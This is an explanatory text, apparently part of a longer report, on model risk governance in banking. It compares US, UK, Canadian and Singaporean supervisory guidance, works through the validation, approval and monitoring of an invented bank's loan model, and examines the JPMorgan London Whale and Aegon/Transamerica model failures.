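| Risk-control staff | 2011: manage validation and may grant temporary exceptions. 2026: not covered. | 2011: monitor limits on use and report problems. 2026: not covered. | 2011: may restrict use, with no stated power to retire. 2026: not covered. |
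| Approving person or committee | 2011 and 2026: approval mentioned, but no approver named. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
| Senior management | 2011: sets policies and ensures effective challenge. 2026: not covered. | 2011: acts on findings and reports to the board. 2026: not covered. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
| Board | 2011: sets the overall framework and tolerance for model risk. 2026: not covered. | 2011: receives reports and directs changes. 2026: not covered. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
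| Internal audit | 2011: checks that validation happens on time. 2026: assesses the bank's practices, if the bank gives it a part. | 2011: checks records and limits on use. 2026: assesses the bank's practices, if the bank gives it a part. | 2011: checks the inventory, which includes recently retired models. 2026: not covered. |

### Was the change a good one?

The agencies justify the new guidance by citing fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. They add that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another. Their best argument is probably that reviewers' time is scarce. If a bank has 3,000 models and a yearly review takes two days, it needs 6,000 days of work a year, or about 27 full-time validators. If it reviews the 600 most important models every year and the others every three years, it needs only 2,800 days. It can use the other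 3,200 to examine more closely the models that could cause it to fail.

Firms in Britain have also complained about the traditional approach. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, at which several participants doubted that validation could keep relying on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, because the newest AI systems are so complex. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The new American guidance partly moves in this direction by accepting that comparing a model with others may be more practical than examining its theory.

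The firms at these meetings had an interest in lighter demands, and they were worried mainly about generative and agentic systems, which the American guidance does not cover. Several of them praised the British guidance as pragmatic, and it assigns roles in much more detail than the new American text. Their complaint was about how validators work, so it is not a reason to stop telling boards and model owners their duties.

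The objection to removing those duties is that someone must both answer for a model and have the power to change it. A conscientious bank that follows the new guidance will probably end up with much the same roles as before, but a careless one may have a model that three departments use and none owns. Under the old guidance, an examiner who found that the model's monitoring reports had gone unread for 18 months could point to the duties of the model owner and senior management. Now she has to argue that the neglect is unsafe, which is hardest to show if the model has not yet lost money.

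The 2011 text referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, which a bank's risk managers could cite in an argument with a head of lending who wanted a model approved quickly. A text that says at the outset that nobody will criticise the bank for ignoring it is much less useful to them. The agencies could fairly reply that, in law, the 2011 text was also only guidance, and that their promise not to criticise banks rests on regulations about guidance in general.

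The case for focusing effort on important models is strong, but the guidance could have dropped the yearly review of trivial models and still described the duties of the board and the model owner. How much the removal of those duties matters will depend on what banks do with their existing committees and job descriptions. A large bank with a working system has little reason to dismantle it. The risk is greater at a bank that is building its system now or needs to cut costs.

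### A named senior manager in Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a firm to make a senior manager accountable for its whole framework for managing model risk, and to record this in the written statement of that manager's responsibilities. The PRA set this out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

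The record matters because British law regulates senior managers of financial firms as individuals. A regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in her area of responsibility. The PRA wants the job to go to the most senior person responsible for the risks from the firm's models. Her duties may include assigning roles, ensuring effective challenge and independent validation, and providing enough staff and adequate systems.

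The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) reports that firms responding to the consultation welcomed the idea of an accountable person and agreed that the head of risk would usually be the right one. But they found the list of duties too prescriptive and thought it blurred the line between the business units that take risks and the staff who control them. The PRA replied that the senior manager answers for the framework, while owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models. A firm may appoint more than one such manager, and these managers may delegate tasks but remain accountable for the framework.

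This division makes the arrangement fairer than it may look. No head of risk can understand 3,000 models, and blaming her for a coding error in one of them would be unreasonable. Suppose the invented bank wrongly refuses thousands of freelancers because its loan officers used the loan model on people it was never meant to score. The officers would have to explain why they ignored the model's stated purpose, the model owner why her monitoring missed this, and the head of risk why the bank had no process that would have caught it. Each would answer for something within their control, unlike the person in a moral crumple zone.

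The PRA also fills the gap over approval. Validators make a recommendation, and a separate committee or individual decides. Whoever approves the model should also make sure that the firm carries out the improvements the validators asked for. This guards against a common failure, in which a committee approves a model subject to corrections and nobody checks whether they are made.

SS1/23 differs sharply from the new American text on the independence of validators. It applies only to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and the PRA expects all of them to give validators separate reporting lines from developers and owners. The invented bank could not put its validator under the head of consumer lending. Validators should also have access to the board or its committees when they are worried about a model.

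The board approves the firm's policies and sets its appetite for model risk, including limits on the use of models and thresholds for acceptable performance. It should also understand the most material models well enough to challenge their outputs. Respondents called these obligations unrealistic. The PRA answered that boards may delegate much of the work to committees and senior management, but that it wants evidence of effective oversight and expects directors to have a general understanding of model risk. A director therefore needs to be able to ask at what level of unemployment a credit model stops being reliable, and to recognise a poor answer, but doesn't need to check the model's mathematics.

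Retired models remain in the inventory for two reasons, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Knowing why a firm dropped a model can help the people who build the next one, and the old model can serve as a "challenger", an alternative whose results the firm compares with those of the model in use. Firms also need policies on how to restrict or prohibit a model's use.

The British definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes methods with qualitative output. The PRA wanted it to cover systems such as those that recommend products to customers, and it does not exclude generative AI. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the principles to complex rule-based methods that matter to the business, even if they are not models.

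SS1/23 does not cover insurers, credit unions, the UK branches of foreign firms, or banks without permission to use their own models for regulatory capital. The invented bank could decide all 50,000 of its loan applications with machine learning and still fall outside SS1/23 if it calculated its capital with the standard formulas. The PRA says that such firms must still manage the risks from their models and may find the principles useful.

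The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) revised the text in April 2026, but only to clarify its status. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) explains that a firm doesn't have to meet these expectations until 12 months after it receives permission to use its own capital model. The principles are supervisory expectations, not rules, so breaching one does not in itself break the law. But a covered firm has to assess itself against them every year, show its board the results and plan how to correct any shortcomings. The PRA can ask to see the assessment and knows which senior manager to contact.

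Individual accountability doesn't guarantee good governance lower down. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises findings published in October 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers. Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions, and arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. The findings don't test SS1/23, because they come from a much wider range of firms. But they suggest that a firm can put a system into use before anyone has worked out who can stop it, even in a country that holds senior managers personally responsible.

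### Canada and Singapore

Canada's new guidance, *Guideline E-23* (2025), is the clearest about who approves a model. It was issued by the federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. It will replace a 2017 guideline that covered only deposit-taking institutions, as the lawyers Austin and Ariganello explain in *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management* (2026).

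OSFI defines a model approver as the person, unit or committee with the authority to approve a model's use, typically after considering a reviewer's findings. The riskier the model, the more senior the approver should be. A manager might approve a tool that forecasts calls to a branch, while a model that decides who gets a mortgage would go to a model risk committee. The risk rating reflects the model's autonomy, its effect on customers and the size of the portfolio. OSFI also says a model should be put into use only if it contributes meaningfully to decisions, risk assessment or some other business purpose and gives reliable results.

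The model owner has a weaker role in Canada than in Britain, where the owner is an individual who is accountable for the model. The Canadian owner can be a whole unit, and its job is to coordinate development, deployment, monitoring and documentation. An institution could comply by listing "Retail Credit Analytics" as the owner of its mortgage model. If that model failed, managers might then have to work out which member of the unit was responsible for monitoring it.

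The OSFI guideline is much more explicit about retiring models than the American guidance. Decommissioning is one of its five components of a model's life, and an institution should modify, replace or decommission a model that is no longer fit for purpose. The institution should keep decommissioned models in its inventory for as long as it considers reasonable. OSFI describes the guideline as a set of principles and expectations. Like SS1/23, it is supervisory guidance, not a statute.

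Singapore has proposed guidelines for AI rather than for models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced a consultation on them in November 2025, in a press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The proposal applied to all financial institutions and covered the oversight of AI risk, controls throughout an AI system's life, and the skills a firm needs. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists human oversight, monitoring and change management among the controls.

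MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. The requirements on oversight and risk-management systems take effect a year later, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities on 7 October 2028. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition for all the requirements. If these dates are right, firms have an extra year to meet the second group. The guidelines cover all forms of AI, including the generative systems that the American agencies left out in April. MAS presented the proposal as a statement of supervisory expectations. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, though it can affect how MAS rates a firm's risk.

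None of these texts binds a bank as a statute does, but a bank that works in several countries can't just choose which one to follow. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies SS1/23 to a whole British group, including its foreign subsidiaries and branches. If a covered British bank owns a lender in New York, that lender's credit models need individual owners, validators with separate reporting lines, and coverage by a framework for which a senior manager in London is accountable. SS1/23 doesn't apply to an American bank's London branch.

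## Approving a model for use

The head of consumer lending at the invented bank wants the new loan model running by spring. Before a committee can decide whether to approve it, the bank has to register the model, work out how much damage it could do, and have someone other than its developers test it. Supervisors' texts differ on who should take these steps and how thoroughly, but they all set out much the same sequence, both for models a bank buys and for those it builds. JPMorgan rushed this process in 2012, and the fund managers Aegon and Transamerica largely skipped it before launching products in 2011.

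### Registering and rating the model

The model goes into the inventory while analysts are still developing it. The Federal Reserve lets each bank decide what its inventory contains, as long as there is enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The invented bank's entry lists the loan model's purpose, owner, data sources and the systems that will receive its estimates. The head of consumer lending signs the entry as model owner.

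Early registration makes it harder for a model to come into use without anyone approving it. Suppose an analyst shares a spreadsheet of trial scores, and loan officers start to consult it in borderline cases. The bank is then using an unapproved model, and its risk staff have no reason to look for it because they don't know it exists. The FDIC warned in the older guidance that spreadsheets and similar home-made tools were particularly prone to model risk.

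Next, the bank's model-risk staff rate the model. Exposure is the easiest part because they can calculate it. At an average of $10,000 each, 30,000 loans a year come to $300 million of new lending. Purpose takes more judgement. The Federal Reserve treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as generally riskier than others, and this one determines most of the credit risk in the bank's personal loans. Its inherent risk is also high, because it is complex and the bank lacks some of the data it needs, as the validator will find. The head of model risk signs a rating of "high".

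The model owner should not set this rating, since a lower one would get her a quicker and cheaper review. Averaging scores can also make the rating too low. If a bank scores exposure, purpose and inherent risk from 1 to 3 and takes the average, a simple formula that prices every mortgage might score 3, 3 and 1 and be rated medium, although an error in it would affect every mortgage customer. A model that forecasts calls to a branch, by contrast, may need only an inventory entry and an occasional check that nobody has started using it for something more important.

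### What the validator tests

The validator first checks conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. For a machine-learning model, the validator may learn more from interpretability measures than from theory. These measures estimate how much each fact about an applicant contributes to the result, and the Federal Reserve accepts them as a practical alternative.

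Her most serious finding concerns the data used to fit the model, not the mathematics. The analysts fitted it to people who received loans, because the bank has seen only their repayments. But the head of consumer lending wants the new model in order to accept people whom the old scorecard refused. The analysts assumed that those people would behave like accepted borrowers with the same income and payment history, which may be wrong. Loan officers sometimes overruled the scorecard because they knew something reassuring about an applicant, so the weak-looking applicants who got loans may have been safer than the ones who did not. The bank cannot settle the question by testing the model on its past loans.

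She also runs a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. Adding $20 to one applicant's monthly income raises the estimated probability of default from 6% to 11%, which would turn an approval into a refusal. The jump occurs because there are too few past loans in that income band, and the analysts correct the problem.

Then come the tests on loans that the analysts did not use to fit the model. On 10,000 loans held back at random from the same years, the model predicts a default rate of 4.0% and the actual rate is 4.1%. On 8,000 loans from the following year, it again predicts 4.0%, but 5.0% defaulted. The model expected 320 defaults and there were 400. If defaults were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the total by about

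√(8,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 17.5,

so a gap of 80 is more than four times the usual variation. Defaults are not fully independent, because a closing factory can ruin many borrowers at once, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The random sample could not have revealed it, because those loans came from the same economic conditions as the ones used to fit the model. For a similar reason, the FDIC did not accept tests on held-back data as a substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that its developers did not use.

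Finally, the validator compares the model with others on the same loans. A common measure uses random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, and counts how often the model gives the defaulter the higher estimate of default. The old scorecard ranks 71% of pairs correctly, a plain logistic regression fitted to the new model's data 77%, and the new model 79%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from newer data rather than machine learning. The analysts estimate that the last two percentage points would prevent 75 defaults a year, saving $300,000 at $4,000 each. The committee can weigh this saving against the cost of checking a model that is harder to understand.

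Comparing models does not show which one is right. The FDIC pointed out that a benchmark is only another prediction, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate, and a close match should not reassure a bank too much. All three models here were trained on data from accepted borrowers, so they could all be wrong about applicants who were not accepted.

The validator signs a report with three main findings. The model ranks salaried borrowers well, it predicted a default rate a fifth below the actual one on the later loans, and nobody has tested it on the kind of applicant it is meant to approve.

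### Yes, no, or yes with limits

At the invented bank, the chief risk officer, the finance director and the head of compliance vote on the model. The head of consumer lending presents it and answers questions but has no vote, because her bonus depends on how much the bank lends.

The committee could refuse to approve the model. Under the older guidance, the FDIC wanted banks to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework. If a deficiency was significant but fixable, a bank was to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiency was fixed. Refusing would do the invented bank relatively little harm, since the old scorecard still works. But the bank still wouldn't know whether the people it rejects using the scorecard would repay, because it can only find out by lending to some of them.

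The committee approves the model with limits. The bank may use it only for salaried applicants. The analysts must first raise the model's estimates to match the later loans, and the validator must check the correction. The bank may make no more than 2,000 loans in the first year to applicants whom the old scorecard would have refused, and none above $5,000. These loans will test the analysts' assumption. If one in ten of the borrowers defaulted, at a cost of $4,000 each, the bank would lose $800,000 on the defaults.

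The approval also lapses after 12 months unless the committee renews it. The bank won't have two-year default figures by then, but it will know how many borrowers have missed payments. The FDIC recommended early-warning measures like this for models with long forecast horizons.

Without an expiry date, a limited approval easily becomes a full one, because the committee moves on to other models and nobody checks the conditions recorded in its minutes. With an expiry date, the model goes out of use unless the committee renews the approval, so the head of consumer lending has a strong reason to provide the evidence on time. Software can enforce a numerical limit, such as a cap of 2,000 loans, by blocking any loan above it. A condition such as "improve the documentation" is harder to enforce, and needs a named person, a deadline and a stated consequence for missing it.

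### Use before validation is finished

A bank sometimes has a good reason to use a model before validation is finished. Suppose that a new law will ban lenders from using postcodes from the first of next month, and the bank's old scorecard relies on them. The new model does not, but its validation will take another six weeks. Unless the bank uses the new model early, it will have to stop lending or break the law.

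The third choice is defensible if the bank limits what the model can do in the meantime. It could lower the cut-off from 8% to 6%, have a loan officer review every loan above $10,000, and count missed payments weekly. The loan officers and senior managers should know which tests are outstanding. The committee, not the head of consumer lending, should sign the exception. It should base its decision on the work the validator has completed and a written account of what remains.

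The Federal Reserve does not define how urgent the need must be to justify early use, or suggest a time limit. Both gaps matter because nearly every sponsor thinks their model is urgent. A reasonable test is what would happen if the bank waited. In the postcode example, lending would stop. If the bank would only miss a sales target, it can keep using the old scorecard until the validator finishes. An exception should also have an end date, because otherwise the bank may still be using the unvalidated model two years later.

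### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan already had a working model when it hurried to approve another. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that had not been lent out. Its holdings included the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a large collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The press later called a London trader who worked on the portfolio the London Whale. The bank's task force published an account of the affair in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published another that March.

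The bank measured VaR at the 5% level, so losses should have exceeded it on about one trading day in 20. The investment office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. The Senate subcommittee found that in January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over its limit too. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

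Staff in the investment office were already working on a different solution. They thought the existing model overstated the portfolio's risk, and new international capital rules gave them another reason to replace it. A quantitative analyst in the office had been developing a new model since 2011. According to the task force, he had never developed a VaR model before, and the bank did not give him the support he asked for. The employee who operated the finished model reported to the analyst, so he would have had to tell his own boss about any mistake in it.

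The Model Review Group, which belonged to the bank's risk department and not to the investment office, had the power to approve the model. According to the task force's findings, reprinted by the consultancy Calleam, the group required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results sufficiently. It concentrated on the method and on test results that the investment office had submitted. It did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's because it assumed that the new model, being more sophisticated, would be more accurate. The reviewers approved the model even though they had noticed that staff were calculating VaR by hand in spreadsheets.

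The reviewers approved the model on the condition that the investment office automate the calculation. But the task force found that the reviewers had no basis for believing the office could do this in the time allowed, and that neither they nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had. Employees kept copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. The task force also found some evidence that the review group had sped up its review under pressure from the investment office, and thought this might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

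When the new model took effect in late January, the office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. The office was back within its limit without selling anything. A drop that large could have been correct if the old model had been badly wrong, but the reviewers would have had to ask for an explanation, and they could do that only if they compared the two models' figures. The American guidance of 2011, then nine months old, recommended this comparison when a bank adjusts a model.

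One error the bank later found was in a formula for the relative change in a rate. The analyst had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which always halves the result. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the intended formula gives 0.10 / 1.05, or 9.5%, whereas the spreadsheet would give 0.10 / 2.10, or 4.8%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility that went into the model, but could not say by how much this lowered VaR. The new model also used a different method, so the whole fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million cannot be blamed on this formula.

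The bank withdrew the new model on 10 May 2012 and went back to the old one. The investment office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one.

### What the model caused and what the trading caused

On the day it withdrew the model, JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the loss grew to nearly $6 billion over the following months. The Senate subcommittee put the loss at $6.2 billion.

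The bank lost the money because its traders had built up enormous positions that fell in value; the VaR model itself made no trades. By the subcommittee's count, the portfolio's net size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an early summary of the bank's findings, blamed poor judgement, execution and escalation in the investment office, and scrutiny that had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

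The traders also put overly favourable prices on their positions, and the SEC found that weak checks on those prices concealed losses in the first quarter. The bank later cut its reported profit for that quarter by $459 million. A correct VaR model would not have prevented this, because the prices did not come from the model.

The new model removed a warning that had already reached the chief executive. At an average of $129 million, the office would have been over its $95 million limit for much of the quarter. The executives would have had to make the traders reduce their positions or openly accept more risk.

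The managers might well have agreed to more risk. They had raised the bank's limit in January, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits, on five different measures, in the first four months of the year. In early March, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the actual loss. A senior risk officer in the investment office wrote that the numbers looked like garbage. The faulty VaR model probably made the loss larger by allowing the positions to grow unchallenged, but nobody can say by how much, because managers who dismissed that estimate might also have dismissed a warning from an accurate VaR model.

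### Aegon and Transamerica

A group of reviewers examined the model at JPMorgan, but the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) describes a firm that had no written policy on validating its models for the first two years they were in use. The firm, a subsidiary of the Dutch insurer Aegon, developed the models to choose investments for funds and accounts that its Transamerica affiliates sold. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

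In 2010 the firm gave the job of building the models to an analyst who had recently completed an MBA. He had no experience managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modelling. He followed no formal process for checking his work, and the firm gave him no meaningful guidance or oversight. By autumn 2011, ten of the funds and strategies were on the market.

That autumn, internal auditors found that the firm had no formal controls to make sure its models worked as expected, and warned that errors might stay hidden. Two senior managers estimated that they could fix this by the end of March 2012. When an employee in the risk department learned that the firm was about to launch another fund, the Transamerica Tactical Income Fund, before finishing and validating the fund's model, he emailed senior management. He wrote that he understood why the firm wanted to start collecting investors'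 money, but that it was continuing to "put the cart before the horse". Months earlier, staff at a Transamerica affiliate had discussed the risk that the analyst might make a mistake, but they did not tell their clients about it.

Management went ahead with the launch as planned and arranged a "peer review" that would finish after the fund had opened and would not examine the model's logic, method or formulas. Within three days of the launch, the review had found that the model's allocations to different investments did not add up to 100%. The firm corrected the errors the review found but did not look for others. In November 2012, eight months after the date by which managers had expected to fix the problem, it launched two more funds that used versions of the same unvalidated model.

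Formal validation began in the summer of 2013 and found mistakes in the model's "logic, methodology, and basic math". The firm concluded that the model was not fit for purpose and stopped using it that September without telling investors or the funds' boards. The firm's models turned out to contain more than 50 errors.

The companies had advertised the funds as "emotionless" and model-driven, and the SEC reasoned that this implied the models worked. The companies were therefore legally at fault for selling the funds without confirming that the models worked or disclosing the risks, not simply for skipping a validation step. Four Transamerica entities had to refund $97 million, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018). The SEC also brought companion cases against two individuals, Bradley Beman and Kevin Giles, according to its *In the Matter of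 Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022).

In a 2012 podcast, the analyst said that the model handled the trades and allocations and that he could not override it. His job was to make sure that the models were right. The firm did not let people change the model's outputs, which it presented to customers as an advantage, and it left the developer to judge his own model. Ruling out overrides can be sensible, but it makes approval more important because nobody will catch a bad result later.

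### Who could have refused

The reviewers in JPMorgan's Model Review Group could reject the model, and they were independent in the usual sense, since they worked in a different department from the people who wanted it. But those people supplied much of the evidence and were pressing the reviewers to finish. The separate reporting line was of limited use because the reviewers accepted the applicants' own tests and declined to run the one comparison that would have made them suspicious.

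At the Aegon subsidiary, no one had to approve a model before launch, so the launches went ahead even though the subsidiary's auditors and its risk employee had correctly criticized the models. The parent company required subsidiaries to test models before managing money with them, but the subsidiary ignored this policy. The critics had the expertise and independence that effective challenge requires, but lacked the standing to do anything about the problems they saw.

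JPMorgan's experience gives some support to the Federal Reserve's current position that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Separation may still help, though. The investment office could pressure reviewers in another department, but it would presumably have found it easier to pressure reviewers whose pay it controlled. A bank can protect its reviewers further by having them choose and run the important tests themselves, and by requiring a second signature when the department requesting a model is breaching a limit that the model would relax.

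Aegon's problem called for a simpler control, such as trading software that will not load a model without a recorded approval. A manager who wanted to launch early would then have had to persuade somebody to sign, and the employee who sent the email could have refused.

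## Reviewing a model in use

A committee approving a model has only evidence about the past. Borrowers later lose their jobs, rivals leave the market and the bank launches new products, so somebody has to keep checking that the model still works. The Federal Reserve treats this monitoring as part of validation. Measuring a model's performance is usually easier than deciding what to do about a bad result. At AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Silicon Valley Bank, people inside the firm knew of a problem long before the public did, and the firms' worst failures were in how they responded.

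### What the bank measures and who has to act

The invented bank has to wait two years for full default figures, so until then it relies on earlier but weaker evidence. On the day an application arrives, the bank can compare the applicant with the people whose records the analysts used to build the model. After six months, it can see who has missed a payment.

Suppose that 1.5% of similar borrowers in the past missed a payment within six months. The bank made 2,500 loans in January, so it would expect about 38 of those borrowers to have missed one, but 62 have. Chance alone would typically move the total by about six, so something has changed. The problem may not be in the model. A new payment system might have rejected some direct debits, in which case the borrowers will catch up within weeks and few will default.

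The bank also counts how often loan officers overrule the model. If they rejected 3% of its recommendations in spring and reject 12% in autumn, they may have noticed something that is not yet in the data, or their manager may have told them to lend more. The bank can't tell which from the rate alone, but it probably can by talking to two or three officers.

Each month the analysts send a report of these figures to the model owner and the head of model risk at the same time. If the owner received it first, she could delay or soften it, and her bonus gives her a reason to. But she needs to see it, because she knows things about the business that the risk staff don't.

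The Federal Reserve leaves banks to set performance thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses them. A threshold is of little use unless crossing it requires a particular person to act by a particular date. The invented bank's policy gives the model owner ten working days to explain a moderate deviation in writing. After a large one, the head of model risk must restrict the model within two days, and the committee meets within two weeks. Without such a policy, a dozen people can receive the same worrying chart every month and each reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

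### When the applicants change

Lenders often use the population stability index to measure how far today's applicants differ from those the model's developers expected. The analysts divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band with the expected share:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share in a band, a is the actual share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. The analysts at the invented bank chose four bands that each held a quarter of the applicants in the original data. Six months after launch, the figures look like this:

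| Estimated risk of default | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second highest | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Second lowest | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

No band can reduce the total, because (a − e) and the logarithm always have the same sign. The logarithm also gives more weight to a large proportional change. The drop from 25% to 10% therefore adds nearly twice as much as the rise from 25% to 40%, although both are changes of 15 percentage points.

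Lenders customarily treat an index below 0.10 as a sign of little change and one above 0.25 as a sign of a major shift. The loan model's index is 0.23, between the two. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with about 4,200 applications a month, random variation would produce an index of only about 0.001. But for a small lender with 30 applications a month, random variation would produce an average index of about 0.10, so using 0.10 as the threshold would cause frequent false alarms.

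There is also nothing special about 0.25. If one more applicant in every hundred, or about 42 people a month, moved from the lowest-risk band to the highest, the index would rise to 0.26. A program that withdrew the model at 0.25 would leave it in full use before that change and remove it after, although the bank's situation would be almost the same.

The index also measures only the size of a shift, not its direction. If the top and bottom rows of the table were swapped, and the middle two were swapped as well, the bank would be attracting unusually safe applicants and the index would still be 0.23. The index can also miss a serious failure. In the earlier example of a law that stops lenders suing over unpaid loans, the proportion of borrowers who default might double while the same sorts of people applied as before, and the index would be near zero.

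So a person has to find out what happened. Perhaps the bank began advertising on a price-comparison website and attracted people whom other lenders had refused. The model may be scoring them correctly, in which case the bank should watch their repayments and leave the model alone. Or perhaps the company that supplies income data began reporting income after tax instead of before it. Every applicant would look poorer, and the bank would be refusing people it ought to accept. It would have to correct the data and reconsider those refusals. The head of consumer lending would know about the advertising because she paid for it, but an analyst is more likely to discover the change in the data.

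### Counting the days when losses exceed value at risk

The results of a VaR model arrive much faster, because every trading day provides a new test. The best-known test comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. A bank takes a VaR model at the 1% level, also called a 99% model, and counts the breaches, which are the days in the past 250 trading days when the loss exceeded the estimate. A correct model should have two or three breaches a year, and five or more count against it.

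If each day has the same chance p of a breach, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches in 250 days is

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k).

The fraction with the factorials (250! is 250 × 249 × … × 1) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and for a faulty model that covers only 98% of days, it is 0.02.

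| Breaches in 250 days | Correct model (99% coverage) | Faulty model (98% coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% |

A correct model will therefore have five or more breaches by chance in about 10.8% of years. The faulty model will have four or fewer, and so go undetected, in about 44% of years.

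These error rates are a strong argument against removing models automatically at five breaches. Suppose a bank has 25 VaR models, of which 20 are correct and five have only 98% coverage. In an average year, a program enforcing that rule would remove about two correct models and three faulty ones, and leave two faulty ones running. The bank couldn't tell from the breach counts which removals were mistakes.

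Raising the limit to ten would nearly eliminate false alarms, since a correct model would reach it about once in 4,000 years. But the test would then miss the faulty model about 97% of the time. Waiting for more data would make the test more accurate, but the bank would have to rely on a doubtful model for another year or two.

The test mostly misses small faults, so its errors matter less than they may seem. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a model with 98% coverage understates VaR by about 12%. A model that reported half the correct figure would have about 30 breaches a year, and the bank would probably reach the fifth within two or three months. In real markets, though, large losses tend to come in clusters, so a model that is right on average may have six breaches in one turbulent month and none for the rest of the year. The count also doesn't reflect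 the size of each loss, even though one breach of $30 million is more worrying than five of $100,000.

The Basel Committee's response depends on the number of breaches. Up to four have no consequence. From five to nine, the bank generally has to hold more capital against its trading losses, and it has a chance to explain what went wrong. At ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is faulty, and a bank that fails badly enough can lose permission to use it for calculating capital. A bank can take the same graduated approach to its internal decisions. Software can cut a trading desk's limits at the fifth breach, which does little damage if the model turns out to be sound, and a person can decide whether to replace the model.

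### Recalibrating, correcting or restricting

Once the staff of the invented bank know what has changed, they can recalibrate the model, apply an overlay or restrict the model's use instead of withdrawing it. These responses suit different faults, and the wrong one can conceal a problem.

Recalibration is appropriate if the model still ranks applicants well but its estimates are all too low or too high. Suppose that 6% of the borrowers with an estimated default probability of 4% default. In the logistic formula, adding about 0.43 to z turns an estimate of 4% into one of 6%. It also turns an estimate of 6% into one of 8.9%, which puts applicants the bank used to accept above its 8% cut-off, but the order of applicants stays the same. If the model gives freelancers better scores than they deserve compared with salaried workers, adding the same amount to everyone's z will not help, and the analysts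 will have to rebuild the model.

An overlay lets the committee use information that is not in the data. Suppose a car maker announces that it will close the factory that employs much of a town. The model's data don't include the announcement, so the committee adds three percentage points to the estimate for every applicant who lives in the town. The size of the increase is a guess, but it is probably more accurate than making no adjustment.

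People seldom check overlays afterwards. Two years later, the bank has 400 borrowers in the town. The model gave them an average 4% chance of default, or 16 defaults, and the overlay raised this to 7%, or 28. In fact, 19 defaulted. The committee was right that the closure would hurt, but it overreacted and refused loans to some people who would have repaid. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing outcomes with predictions when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, and the same check is just as useful for an overlay. Like a limited approval, an overlay should have an expiry date, because conditions may change, for example if a new employer moves into the factory.

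A restriction is best when the staff don't yet know what is wrong. The bank could stop using the model for applicants from the price-comparison website, or have a loan officer examine every application with an estimate between 6% and 8%. Neither measure requires anyone to know the correct estimate. The bank loses some business, but it can lift the restriction in a day if the staff find nothing wrong.

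The head of consumer lending should be free to make her model more cautious without asking anyone, but she should need the validator's agreement to make it less cautious, because she benefits from that change and can more easily persuade herself that it is justified. The same rule would apply to a treasurer who wants to relax a model of interest-rate risk.

### A concealed error at AXA Rosenberg

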